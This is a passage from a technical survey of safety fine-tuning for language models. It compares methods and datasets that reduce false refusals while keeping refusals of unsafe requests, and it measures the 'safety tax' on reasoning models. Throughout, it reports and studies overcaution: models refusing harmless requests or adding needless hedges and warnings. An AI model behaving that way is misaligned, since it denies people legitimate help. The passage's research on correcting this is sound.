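The 248 matched examples prevented far more false refusals than the 22,000 general ones, but failures to refuse unsafe requests rose by four to seven percentage points. The harmless examples had to resemble the unsafe ones closely to be effective. With versions that dropped one element, Llama refused 54.6% of the ordinary requests. With the least similar versions, it refused 60.3%, about as many as with Alpaca.

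The comparison with Alpaca probably exaggerates the benefit. A model just trained on 22,000 helpful answers shouldn't refuse 96% of school mathematics problems, and Kim and Kim saw no similar effect when they mixed Alpaca with refusals. The training set-up may have given each refusal too much influence. A better-balanced mix would have produced fewer unnecessary refusals for the matched examples to correct.

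The scoring is also weak because both error rates come from a search for stock refusal phrases. If a model trained on triggers told the filing cabinet thief to ask the office manager for a key, the search would count this as a failure to refuse.

### One unsafe request and three harmless ones

Suppose the training data contains the request "How do I get into my neighbour's house while they are away and take the jewellery?", paired with a refusal. The trigger phrase is "get into my neighbour's house while they are away". These three harmless requests contain the same phrase:

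| Harmless request | Training answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm feeding the cat. How do I get into my neighbour's house while they are away without setting off the alarm?" | "Ask for the alarm code before they leave, and find out where the keypad is. Most alarms give you about 30 seconds after the door opens, so go straight to the keypad and enter the code. If the alarm goes off anyway, enter the code again and ring your neighbour." |
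| "Water is coming under the door. Should I get into my neighbour's house while they are away?" | "Ring your neighbour first, because someone nearby may have a key. If you can't reach them, turn the water off at the outside stop valve and call the building manager. If the water is near anything electrical, call the fire service." |
| "Write a three-sentence story about a cat who plans to get into my neighbour's house while they are away." | "Biscuit watched the car leave, then squeezed through the kitchen window. By evening she had slept on every bed and eaten the butter. When the family came home on Sunday, she was sitting on the doorstep as if she had never moved." |

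Without the harmless requests, a model can fit the data equally well by refusing to help with theft or by refusing whenever the trigger phrase appears. If the data includes them, a model that relied only on the phrase would do best by refusing a quarter of the time, with an average loss of about 0.56 on the choice between helping and refusing. A model that distinguished theft from the harmless requests could bring that loss close to zero.

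The three requests don't remove every shortcut. The word "jewellery" still appears only in the unsafe request, so the model could learn to refuse any question about jewellery. A fourth, harmless example about taking jewellery through airport security would help. This is a reason to write several harmless requests for each unsafe one, each reusing different words from it.

### Contrastive refinement

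In March 2026, Lu and colleagues proposed adding a stage called contrastive refinement before the model is trained on any refusals. It is meant to lower $K$, the similarity that lets refusals spread from unsafe requests to prompts that resemble them.

The stage uses 500 unsafe requests and the 250 safe prompts from XSTest, without responses. Training makes the model's internal states more alike for two prompts from the same set and less alike for two prompts from different sets. It gives the most weight to the pairs the model separates least well. The researchers applied this at a middle layer (the 13th in the Qwen models and the 15th in Llama) and froze all later layers. They then ran standard fine-tuning on their usual mix of Alpaca examples and refusals.

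Under some simplifying assumptions, they show that

$$\lVert K(x', x) \rVert \le c\, h_{x'}^{\top} Q\, h_x + \Delta$$

where $h_x$ and $h_{x'}$ are the internal states at that layer for the two prompts, $Q$ weights different parts of those states, $c$ is a constant, and $\Delta$ is a small error. Making the states less alike lowers the upper limit on $K$. That doesn't guarantee a lower $K$, but the team estimated it for 25 prompts of each kind and found a substantial drop.

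The table compares refinement with ordinary fine-tuning, and with adding the XSTest prompts to the fine-tuning data instead.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench answered | OKTest answered | Unsafe requests with a safe reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 72% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | XSTest prompts added | 69% | 76% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Contrastive refinement | 83% | 86% | 81% |
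| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 34% | 87% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest prompts added | 53% | 85% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Contrastive refinement | 71% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 59% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B | XSTest prompts added | 59% | 87% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B | Contrastive refinement | 85% | 92% | 91% |

Refinement clearly worked better than adding the same prompts to the fine-tuning data, and safety changed little in the two larger models. The models answered even more of XSTest's prompts, but they had trained on those prompts. A response again counted as an answer if a search found no refusal words in it.

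Adding harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones had surprisingly little effect here. One likely reason is that there were only 250 of them against 1,000 refusals, whereas Xue and colleagues built a harmless request from each unsafe one. The XSTest prompts also weren't written to match the unsafe requests in the training data.

Refinement lowered Llama's score on the harder ARC science questions from 56% to 51%, and on OpenbookQA from 45% to 39%. A GPT-4o-mini judge also picked the ordinary model's answers more often for Llama and the larger Qwen, with the refined models winning about 46% of comparisons. A developer with little experience of training on internal states would probably do better to start with more and closer look-alike prompts.

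### Training on groups with the same intent

A model can also learn to refuse because of a request's form. If the only role-play scenarios in the safety data are attempts to get harmful help, the model may start refusing role-play. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (August 2026) puts harmless requests into the same forms.

The researchers took 250 unsafe requests and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, and rewrote each request in the same seven forms. All versions of one request make up an intent group. In the training response, the model first restates the plain request, then gives its own original reply to it. Adding two plain versions of each unsafe request brought the total to 5,750 examples.

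Ordinary SFT on these examples made Qwen much safer but left it refusing 69.7% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. The researchers therefore added a loss that works on whole groups. At the point where the model has restated the request and is about to reply, they compute a score

$$s(x) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \ell(r) - \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \ell(c)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's raw score for a token, $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of tokens that typically begin a refusal, and $\mathcal{C}$ is a set that typically begin an answer. The full loss for three versions from one group is

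$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\big(\text{Var}(s) + \gamma\,[m \mp \bar{s}]_+\big)$$

The variance term penalises a model whose decision changes with the form. The last term pushes the average score $\bar{s}$ above $m$ for unsafe groups (minus sign) and below $-m$ for harmless ones (plus sign). It is zero once the score is past that margin.

| Model | Reworded unsafe requests refused | OR-Bench hard prompts refused | XSTest safe prompts refused |
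|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 22.1% | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after | 46.7% | 17.4% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 30.5% | 30.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after | 42.2% | 38.9% | 12.9% |

Both models became safer, but each refused more harmless prompts on one of the two tests. The team also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and repeated all the experiments with a second source of unsafe requests. Refusals on OR-Bench fell only for Qwen, and rose by 8 to 13 percentage points in all four experiments with Llama and Mistral.

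The good Qwen result also depends heavily on the margin $m$. The model refused 17.4% of OR-Bench's prompts with a margin of 5, 29.3% with 2.5, and 61.3% with 10 and the same $\gamma$. It refused 74.5% with only the variance term and 48.7% with only the other term.

Matching the form wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers put the harmless requests into the shared forms but left out the restatement and the group loss, Qwen refused 76.0% of OR-Bench's prompts, more than with plain Alpaca requests. This is probably because a role-play about a recipe doesn't mention any of the alarming subjects in OR-Bench. Harmless examples need to share the vocabulary of the unsafe requests as well as their form.

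### Ready-made sets of look-alike prompts

Developers can also use existing data such as *FalseReject*, which provides about 15,000 training prompts with answers, covering 44 categories of harm. To create the prompts, one model lists the people, places, objects and ideas in real unsafe requests. A second model uses these to write a prompt meant to look dangerous but be harmless, and a third judges whether it is harmless. The prompt is kept only if at least one of several test models refuses it and a final check confirms that it is harmless.

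In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) built 3,000 harmless prompts by a process like selective breeding. GPT-4o rewrote a harmless prompt with alarming words, suspicious contexts or strong emotion, then combined the versions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused most confidently. One example is a request for a "dangerous" cake that will "explode with flavour". After supervised fine-tuning on these prompts with answers from GPT-4o, the same Llama model produced up to 29.85% fewer false refusals than after training on the next-best dataset, without a loss of safety. The improvement could be smaller for other models, because the process selected prompts that this one refused.

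A newer set, FakeHarm, comes from *Safety for Whom?* (September 2026) and has 11,955 prompts of 18 types, such as words with two meanings, violent figures of speech and historical events. A second model checks that each prompt is harmless and that the reply isn't a refusal. The set is unbalanced. More than a quarter of the prompts are based on words with two meanings, while many of the other types have only 60 to 110 prompts each.

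### How hesitant answers teach hesitation

Because SFT trains a model to imitate the whole answer, a harmless prompt that resembles an unsafe one can reinforce some of the over-refusal it was meant to correct if its answer opens with a hedged refusal. If the answer about feeding the neighbour's cat began "I can't help you enter someone's home, but if you have permission", the model would again learn to associate the trigger phrase with the start of a refusal.

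The answers in *FalseReject* don't refuse, but they are cautious. Each one distinguishes the safe and unsafe meanings of the request, answers the safe one in detail, explains any concerns about the other, and ends with a reminder to be careful. This format suits a question about mixing cleaning products, but using it for a question about killing a Linux process would teach the model to add unnecessary warnings.

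Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on 12,000 general reasoning examples gave safe replies to only 17% of AdvBench's unsafe requests. Adding 1,300 *FalseReject* examples with written reasoning to the training data raised the figure to 100%. All of the added prompts were harmless, and their answers were written to avoid refusals, so the model apparently learned to be careful from the reasoning and warnings.

False refusals fell as well. When *FalseReject* was added to general examples from Tülu 3's public data, the share of OR-Bench's hard prompts that got a useful reply rose from 45% to 65%. On *FalseReject*'s own test prompts, that share rose from 57% to 99%. However, this measure counts a safe partial answer as useful, so a model could score 99% while hedging nearly every reply. Counting full answers separately would show how much the model had learned to hedge.

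The model itself writes FakeHarm's answers, with no instruction to be cautious, but the automatic check only rejects refusals, so an answer with three needless warnings would pass. Before training, a developer should have someone read a sample of the answers and delete any warning that a knowledgeable person wouldn't give.

### Whether too many pairs make a model less safe

The main objection is that a model trained to answer harmless requests that look unsafe may also answer unsafe ones. If refusal spreads from unsafe requests to harmless ones because the two are similar, then helping should also spread from harmless requests to unsafe ones.

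Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured this. They collected unsafe prompts disguised with role-play or hypothetical scenarios, and kept those that sometimes got a harmful reply from the model. They trained the model on these prompts with its own safe replies, then repeated the training with an equal number of harmless prompts in the same style added. The unsafe examples and their order stayed the same, so the difference in results comes from adding the harmless ones. They used either the half of the unsafe prompts that most often got harmful replies ("hardest") or a random half.

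| Model and unsafe prompts | Harmful compliance: unsafe prompts only | Harmful compliance: harmless added | False refusals: unsafe prompts only | False refusals: harmless added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hardest | 2.1% | 5.1% | 83.8% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, random | 3.1% | 7.9% | 78.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hardest | 1.1% | 3.4% | 90.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, random | 0.9% | 6.8% | 91.4% | 52.4% |

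The objection is therefore correct, although the effect was modest. Harmful compliance rose in every case but stayed well below the 11.5% and 20.1% the two models started with. For each model, the version with the larger drop in false refusals also had the larger rise in harmful compliance.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the traffic. For the 8B model trained on the hardest prompts, adding harmless examples prevented 34.8 false refusals per 100 harmless prompts in this style and caused 3 more harmful replies per 100 unsafe ones. If a harmful reply is $w$ times as bad as a false refusal, adding them pays off when

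$$\frac{\text{harmless prompts}}{\text{unsafe prompts}} > \frac{0.030}{0.348}\,w \approx 0.086\,w$$

With $w = 20$, there need to be at least 1.7 harmless prompts in this style for every unsafe one, and with $w = 100$ at least 8.6. A fiction-writing app would easily meet those ratios, but a service that mostly gets disguised prompts from attackers might not.

*Safety for Whom?* found a similar trade-off with more closely matched pairs of harmless and manipulative requests. It trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, then added about 5,000 factual questions on the same subjects. One test pair contrasts a question about an agency's role in Australian refugee policy with a demand to condemn that agency. On 1,539 new pairs, false refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the manipulative requests fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. Training on the harmless examples used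 a loss that kept the model close to its original predictions, so plain SFT might give different results.

The benefit also appears to be mostly limited to the topic of the added examples. In another comparison from the same work, adding harmless partners cut false refusals on the political pairs from 53.0% to 4.6% but left the rate on XSTest, which covers other topics, at 13.2%.

The risk may be greater when a model has already had safety training. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that training such a model to answer harmless prompts it had refused can make it comply with more harmful requests, especially when those prompts make up more of the data. The models in *FalseReject* did not become less safe, but they started as base models, and their training data had only about 10% look-alike prompts, paired with cautious answers. A developer correcting a finished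 assistant should therefore keep refusals in the same training data and measure harmful compliance each time they add look-alike prompts.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta collected "borderline prompts" that closely resembled its unsafe ones. It tested different ratios of the two, measuring how often the model answered unsafe requests and how often it refused harmless ones. Meta used a higher proportion of borderline prompts in more difficult risk areas.

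## Who writes the responses, and how safety training can damage reasoning

People or other models wrote most of the training responses described so far. Using such responses is convenient, but it can seriously damage reasoning models. In one experiment, training a model on a thousand refusals it hadn't written lowered its reasoning ability by more than its reasoning training had raised it.

### What the safety tax measures

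*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax by comparing a model with itself just before safety training:

$$\Delta = J(\theta) - J(\theta_0)$$

Here $J$ is the model's reasoning performance, $\theta_0$ its weights before safety training and $\theta$ its weights afterwards. If $\Delta$ is negative, its size is the tax. A model that falls from 60% to 50% has a tax of ten points, and one that stays level or improves has none. This definition attributes the whole drop to safety training, although any fine-tuning can cause some of it, as An and colleagues saw with Alpaca.

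The idea that alignment training can weaken a model's other abilities predates reasoning models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work on an "alignment tax" in chat models, where reinforcement learning from human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

### The first measurement in reasoning models

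In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, in five passes over 1,000 safety examples, with no general examples. Other researchers had made s1.1-32B by fine-tuning a Qwen chat model on about a thousand worked solutions.

They tried two safety datasets. In their own, DirectRefusal, the reasoning before every refusal is the same short sentence, "I should not answer this question!" The other, from *SafeChain* (2025), has long reasoning before each answer. The tests were AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems).

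| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much better at hard problems but also much more likely to give harmful answers. DirectRefusal reversed both changes and left the model's score on hard problems eight points lower than before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the reasoning-trained model's score by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful replies to almost a third of unsafe requests.

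Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models made from the same Qwen model. Training on DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by eight points without making it safer, but lowered the other model's score by only one point. That other model, also 32B, had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. SafeChain's responses came from a close relative of it, so Huang and colleagues guessed that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write anyway. Most later work on the safety tax starts from this guess.

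The safety scores overstate how well DirectRefusal works, because its training questions came from BeaverTails, the dataset that also supplied the test questions. Some of the test questions are also barely harmful, such as one asking what the f-word is in Spanish. More importantly, the study has no control model trained on 1,000 short answers to harmless questions, which would have shown whether the damage came from the refusals or from the very short reasoning.

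### Why chat models seemed to lose so little

Bianchi and colleagues had added up to 2,000 safety examples to a chat model's training data with almost no change in its benchmark scores. The results differ partly because most benchmarks in chat-model studies need only a short answer, so small errors have little room to build up. Suppose a solution has 200 steps and one wrong step ruins it. If each step is right with probability 0.999, the whole solution is right 82% of the time. If the probability falls to 0.995, the whole solution is right only 37% of the time. Real models can notice and correct mistakes, so the calculation exaggerates the effect, but a change too small to show up in a short answer can still spoil a long one.

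Refusal training can also harm reasoning models more than chat models. A chat model answers and refuses immediately, so training on refusals doesn't change its format. A reasoning model's scores depend on a habit of thinking at length, which s1.1 learned from about a thousand examples. DirectRefusal contains about as many examples of thinking for one sentence and then answering.

Bianchi and colleagues also included at least ten general examples for every safety example, which helped preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, while Huang and colleagues included none. The result from Huang and colleagues therefore comes from a harsh form of safety training that few developers would use on a product, and it can't show how much each difference between the two studies contributed.

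### Curated examples from a stronger model

*SafeChain* took 50,000 requests from WildJailbreak, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, and had a 70B model from the DeepSeek-R1 family answer each one five times. *SafeChain* then used Llama Guard, a model that labels replies as safe or unsafe, to find the requests with five safe replies, and kept one reply at random for each, which left 40,000 examples.

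Keeping only requests whose five replies are all safe removes many of the most useful requests. If the writer model answers a request safely half the time, the chance of keeping that request is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. The dataset therefore consists mostly of requests that the writer model already handled well.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, aimed for a much smaller set:

1. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961.
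2. Following OpenAI's deliberative alignment, they had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning and an answer for each request, with the policy for one of eight safety categories in the prompt.
3. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 10 for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only the 2,368 responses with full marks on all three stayed in.
4. The researchers removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

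The researchers fine-tuned five models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. The safety score is the share of harmful requests that got a safe reply.

| Model size | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
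| 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

The average loss was only 1.1 points. This fits the guess by Huang and colleagues, because these models had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, which also generated the safety data. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary chat models did worse with the same data and were more likely to lose existing knowledge. Training on examples of long reasoning can therefore harm a chat model, much as training on curt refusals harms a reasoning model.

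### Rewriting borrowed responses in the model's own words

If unfamiliar responses cause the damage, a developer could have the model rewrite them before training on them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this in February 2026. Distribution-grounded refinement has four steps:

1. Show the model the borrowed reasoning and ask it to express this in its own words.
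2. Do the same with the borrowed answer.
3. Check each rewrite. If it runs past 5,000 tokens, or contains phrases such as "rephrase" that suggest the model is discussing the task, use the original text instead.
4. Fine-tune the model on the results in the usual way.

In symbols, with $r$ and $a$ for the borrowed reasoning and answer, and $p_r$ and $p_a$ for the rewriting instructions,

$$\tilde r \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid r, p_r), \qquad \tilde a \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid a, p_a), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(\tilde r, \tilde a \mid x)$$

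One training request asks for the best way to sell cannabis online. In the original DirectRefusal example, the reasoning is the usual fixed sentence, which the model rewrote as "For safety, I must not answer this question." The model also added suggestions to the answer, such as selling e-books or courses.

The team trained s1.1-7B on the original and rewritten versions of three datasets. One of them, R1-ACT, has 959 examples whose reasoning follows a fixed pattern of understanding the request, judging whether it is harmful, and either stopping or answering.

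| Training data | Average reasoning accuracy | MATH500 | Safe replies to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 81.4 | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 10.2 | 99.5% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 65.6 | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 20.0 | 98.4% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 59.0 | 98.4% |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 54.3 | 98.4% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 64.4 | 98.1% |

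Rewriting clearly helped with DirectRefusal, recovering 30.2 of the 39.3 points lost, though it made the model slightly less safe. It also helped with s1.1-32B, whose score fell from 68.4 to 47.0 after training on the original refusals but only to 60.1 after training on the rewritten ones.

### Is unfamiliar text really the cause?

The STAR-1 result casts doubt on Xie and colleagues' conclusion that the gap between the safety data and the model's own way of writing is a primary cause of the damage to reasoning. Rewriting the data recovered an average of only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost. That average includes a gain of ten points on MATH500 and a loss of 3.4 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects.

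The s1.1 models learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 also wrote STAR-1. One could argue that STAR-1 was therefore already familiar to them, which left little mismatch to remove. But in that case, training on the original STAR-1 data shouldn't have lowered scores by 17 points.

The variety of the responses fits the pattern better. DirectRefusal repeats one sentence a thousand times, R1-ACT reuses a few stock phrases, and STAR-1's reasoning is different for every request. Rewriting helped more when the original responses were more repetitive, with gains of 30.2 points for DirectRefusal, 21.2 for R1-ACT and 3.4 for STAR-1. It may therefore have helped largely by reducing repetition, which Kim and Kim also found harmful in refusals. To separate the two explanations, someone could have an unrelated model paraphrase DirectRefusal. If that worked as well, the model's own style would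 matter little.

Even after rewriting, training on each dataset lowered the reasoning score by 9 to 16 points, and the training settings probably explain part of this. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high as Wang and colleagues used for STAR-1, where the score fell by no more than three points. When Xie and colleagues switched to QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory, with the lower rate, the model trained on rewritten refusals gave safe replies 98.7% of the time and scored 59.2 on reasoning, slightly better than before safety training. The matching run on the original refusals isn't a useful comparison because the training seems to have had almost no effect. The model's score on every safety test except BeaverTails was the same as before safety training.

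Xie and colleagues also show that reasoning accuracy falls as the model's answers drift from those it gave before training. However, they measured this drift on MATH500 problems. A model that can no longer do mathematics will write different solutions, so the correlation would appear whatever had caused the damage. A better test would measure how unfamiliar the training responses were to the model before training.

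### Ten examples are enough to start refusing

Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on just ten examples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Examples | Safe replies to unsafe requests | XSTest's harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 100.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 51.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 49.2% |
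| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 43.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 81.2% |

Ten examples can't teach a model what is dangerous about weapons, fraud and drugs, so it must have learned most of this earlier. But the ten-example models had learned only roughly when to refuse, and they refused between half and two thirds of the harmless prompts. The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests, whereas the full dataset includes 100 harmless ones, and the model trained on the full set refused far fewer harmless prompts. The extra examples therefore seem to help most with recognizing when to answer. Xie and colleagues don't report reasoning scores for the ten-example models, though training on so few examples might avoid most of the damage to reasoning.

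### Letting the model write its own refusals

A model that can already identify harmful requests may not need responses from another source. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, first posted January 2026) had each model write all its own training responses. For unsafe requests, the researchers added the instruction "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt" before the request, and the model wrote its reasoning and a refusal. It answered harmless requests normally. The researchers used Llama Guard to filter out unsafe responses, then fine-tuned the model on the rest without the instruction. OpenAI makes its safety examples in a similar way, but uses a written policy instead of one short instruction.

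Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason for using the model's own responses. Let $q$ be the distribution that the training responses come from, with unsafe ones removed. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, $\pi_0^{\text{safe}}$ the same model restricted to its safe responses, and $\alpha$ the probability that it responds safely. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\log \alpha + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0^{\text{safe}})$$

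The left side measures how far the training data would move the model from its original behaviour. The first term on the right is the change that becoming safe requires, which is about 2.3 for a model that responds safely 10% of the time. The second term is avoidable, and it is zero when the training responses are the model's own safe ones. Adding the refusal instruction makes it larger than zero, because the instruction changes which safe responses the model tends to write. Lee and colleagues caution that a smaller change doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

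The instruction is necessary because a model that usually complies rarely writes refusals that it can be trained on. When Qwen3-8B was trained without the instruction, using SafeChain's rule of five safe replies, it ended up slightly less safe than before training.

The table compares the method with borrowed data on two of the seven models tested. The harmful reply rates are averages over three test sets.

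| Model and training data | Harmful replies | XSTest safe prompts refused | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 26.0% | 0.4% | 76.1 |
| DirectRefusal | 18.1% | 37.6% | 78.0 |
| SafeChain | 38.9% | 1.2% | 78.7 |
| STAR-1 | 18.3% | 6.8% | 78.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 5.6% | 1.2% | 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-8B, before | 52.0% | 0.4% | 67.7 |
| DirectRefusal | 21.9% | 50.0% | 62.9 |
| SafeChain | 44.4% | 1.6% | 64.1 |
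| STAR-1 | 14.1% | 12.0% | 64.5 |
| ThinkSafe | 24.9% | 1.6% | 67.6 |

ThinkSafe has the best overall balance. STAR-1 did make R1-Distill-8B safer, but with more false refusals and a reasoning score three points lower. SafeChain made Qwen3-8B more harmful.

The tax was also much smaller here than in the earlier experiments, regardless of who wrote the data. DirectRefusal, which had cut s1.1-7B's accuracy by two thirds, left Qwen3-8B slightly better at reasoning. Lee and colleagues trained with LoRA, which changes the model less than training all its weights. A developer worried about the tax should probably try a method like LoRA before seeking better data.

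The ThinkSafe paper's best evidence that unfamiliar data does harm comes from swapping safety data between two models. Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B each wrote data with the ThinkSafe method, then trained on the other's. Reasoning got worse in both, and Qwen lost 22.6 points. R1-Distill is the weaker reasoner, so Qwen may have partly copied worse reasoning. But Qwen ended up well below R1-Distill's own score, which copying alone can't explain.

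Another of their measurements points the other way. They calculated how surprising each dataset was to a model before training, using perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, the ThinkSafe data had a perplexity of 1.55 and the STAR-1 data had 7.35. Yet the model scored 65.0 on reasoning after training on STAR-1, 64.4 after training on ThinkSafe, and 64.9 before training on either. Unfamiliar data can therefore greatly harm reasoning in one case and not harm it in another, and no one has shown why.

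The reasoning in the refusals matters as well. When Lee and colleagues removed it from the unsafe examples but kept it in the harmless ones, R1-Distill-8B became much less safe and its reasoning score fell from 67.6 to 64.1. Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning score also fell, by two points, but the model became slightly safer.

### Correcting the model on its own attempts

ThinkSafe's responses come from the model as it was before training, so as its weights change, they gradually stop matching what the model would write. In May 2026, Fu, Yu and colleagues proposed OPSA in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. OPSA instead trains the model on new responses that it writes during training.

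It uses two copies of the model. The student sees only the request and writes a reply. The teacher, whose weights never change, sees the request with an extra instruction. At every token of the student's reply, training compares the two copies' predictions for the next token and moves the student's towards the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

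Here $y$ is the student's own reply, $\pi_0$ is the teacher and $c$ is the extra instruction given to the teacher. For unsafe requests, $c$ is an instruction to refuse briefly. For harmless ones, it is an instruction to answer fully, without refusing or adding disclaimers. In practice, the team averaged this divergence with its reverse.

Suppose the student starts to answer a request for a counterfeiting guide with "Sure". The teacher, which has been instructed to refuse, gives that word a low probability, so the loss is large and training pushes the student away from it. Where the two copies agree, as in most of a mathematics answer, the loss is close to zero and the weights barely change. Ordinary SFT trains on every token of the example. The largest corrections came in the first ten tokens, where earlier work had found most of the effect of safety training.

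The method only works if the instruction changes the teacher's behaviour. Fu and colleagues measure this with the teacher flip rate, the share of unsafe requests where adding the instruction turns an unsafe reply into a safe one. If the model gives unsafe replies to 80 of 100 requests, and the instruction makes 60 of those safe, the flip rate is 60%. A developer can measure it without training a model. The team had GPT-5.5 write 30 instructions, then trained small models using a weak, a medium and a strong one. The table shows the weakest and the strongest.

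| Model | Flip rate | Harmful replies on HarmBench after training | Harmless prompts refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11% → 78% | 73% → 5% | 0.3% → 23.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19% → 66% | 42% → 9% | 0.0% → 19.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 9% → 54% | 76% → 35% | 4.1% → 16.5% |

A higher flip rate clearly predicted a safer model. False refusals on the benign part of WildJailbreak also rose a lot with the flip rate, as the last column shows. Fu and colleagues say that false refusals did not rise, but the column is taken from their own averages. The flip rate does not measure how the teacher responds to harmless requests, so choosing an instruction by flip rate alone favors strict ones. A developer could also measure the share of harmless requests that the same instruction makes the teacher refuse.

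In the main experiment, every method used SafeChain's requests and trained all the model's weights. The harmless prompts in this table come from the same set as before.

| Model | Harmful replies: ThinkSafe | Harmful replies: OPSA | Harmless refused: ThinkSafe | Harmless refused: OPSA | Reasoning: before | Reasoning: ThinkSafe | Reasoning: OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0% | 15.4% | 24.4% | 7.6% | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
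| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 20.8% | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 1.9% | 14.9% | 11.3% | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0% | 32.3% | 27.0% | 8.7% | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0% | 8.8% | 14.6% | 8.1% | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

OPSA preserved more reasoning ability in all five models, by three points on average, and two of them reasoned better after training than before. It also reduced false refusals in four models but nearly tripled them in Qwen3-1.7B. On XSTest, models trained with either method refused about 5% of harmless prompts or fewer.

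Most of the reasoning gain comes from one coding test, HumanEval, where OPSA led by 8.7 points on average. That test has only 164 problems, and each model attempted each problem once. OPSA's lead on school mathematics was under one point.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training on fresh attempts. OPSA instructed its teacher to be helpful on harmless requests, and ThinkSafe has no equivalent instruction. This difference could explain part of the drop in false refusals. When Lee and colleagues tried a similar method on Qwen3-0.6B with their short refusal instruction and no instruction for harmless requests, it did only slightly better than ThinkSafe on both safety and reasoning.

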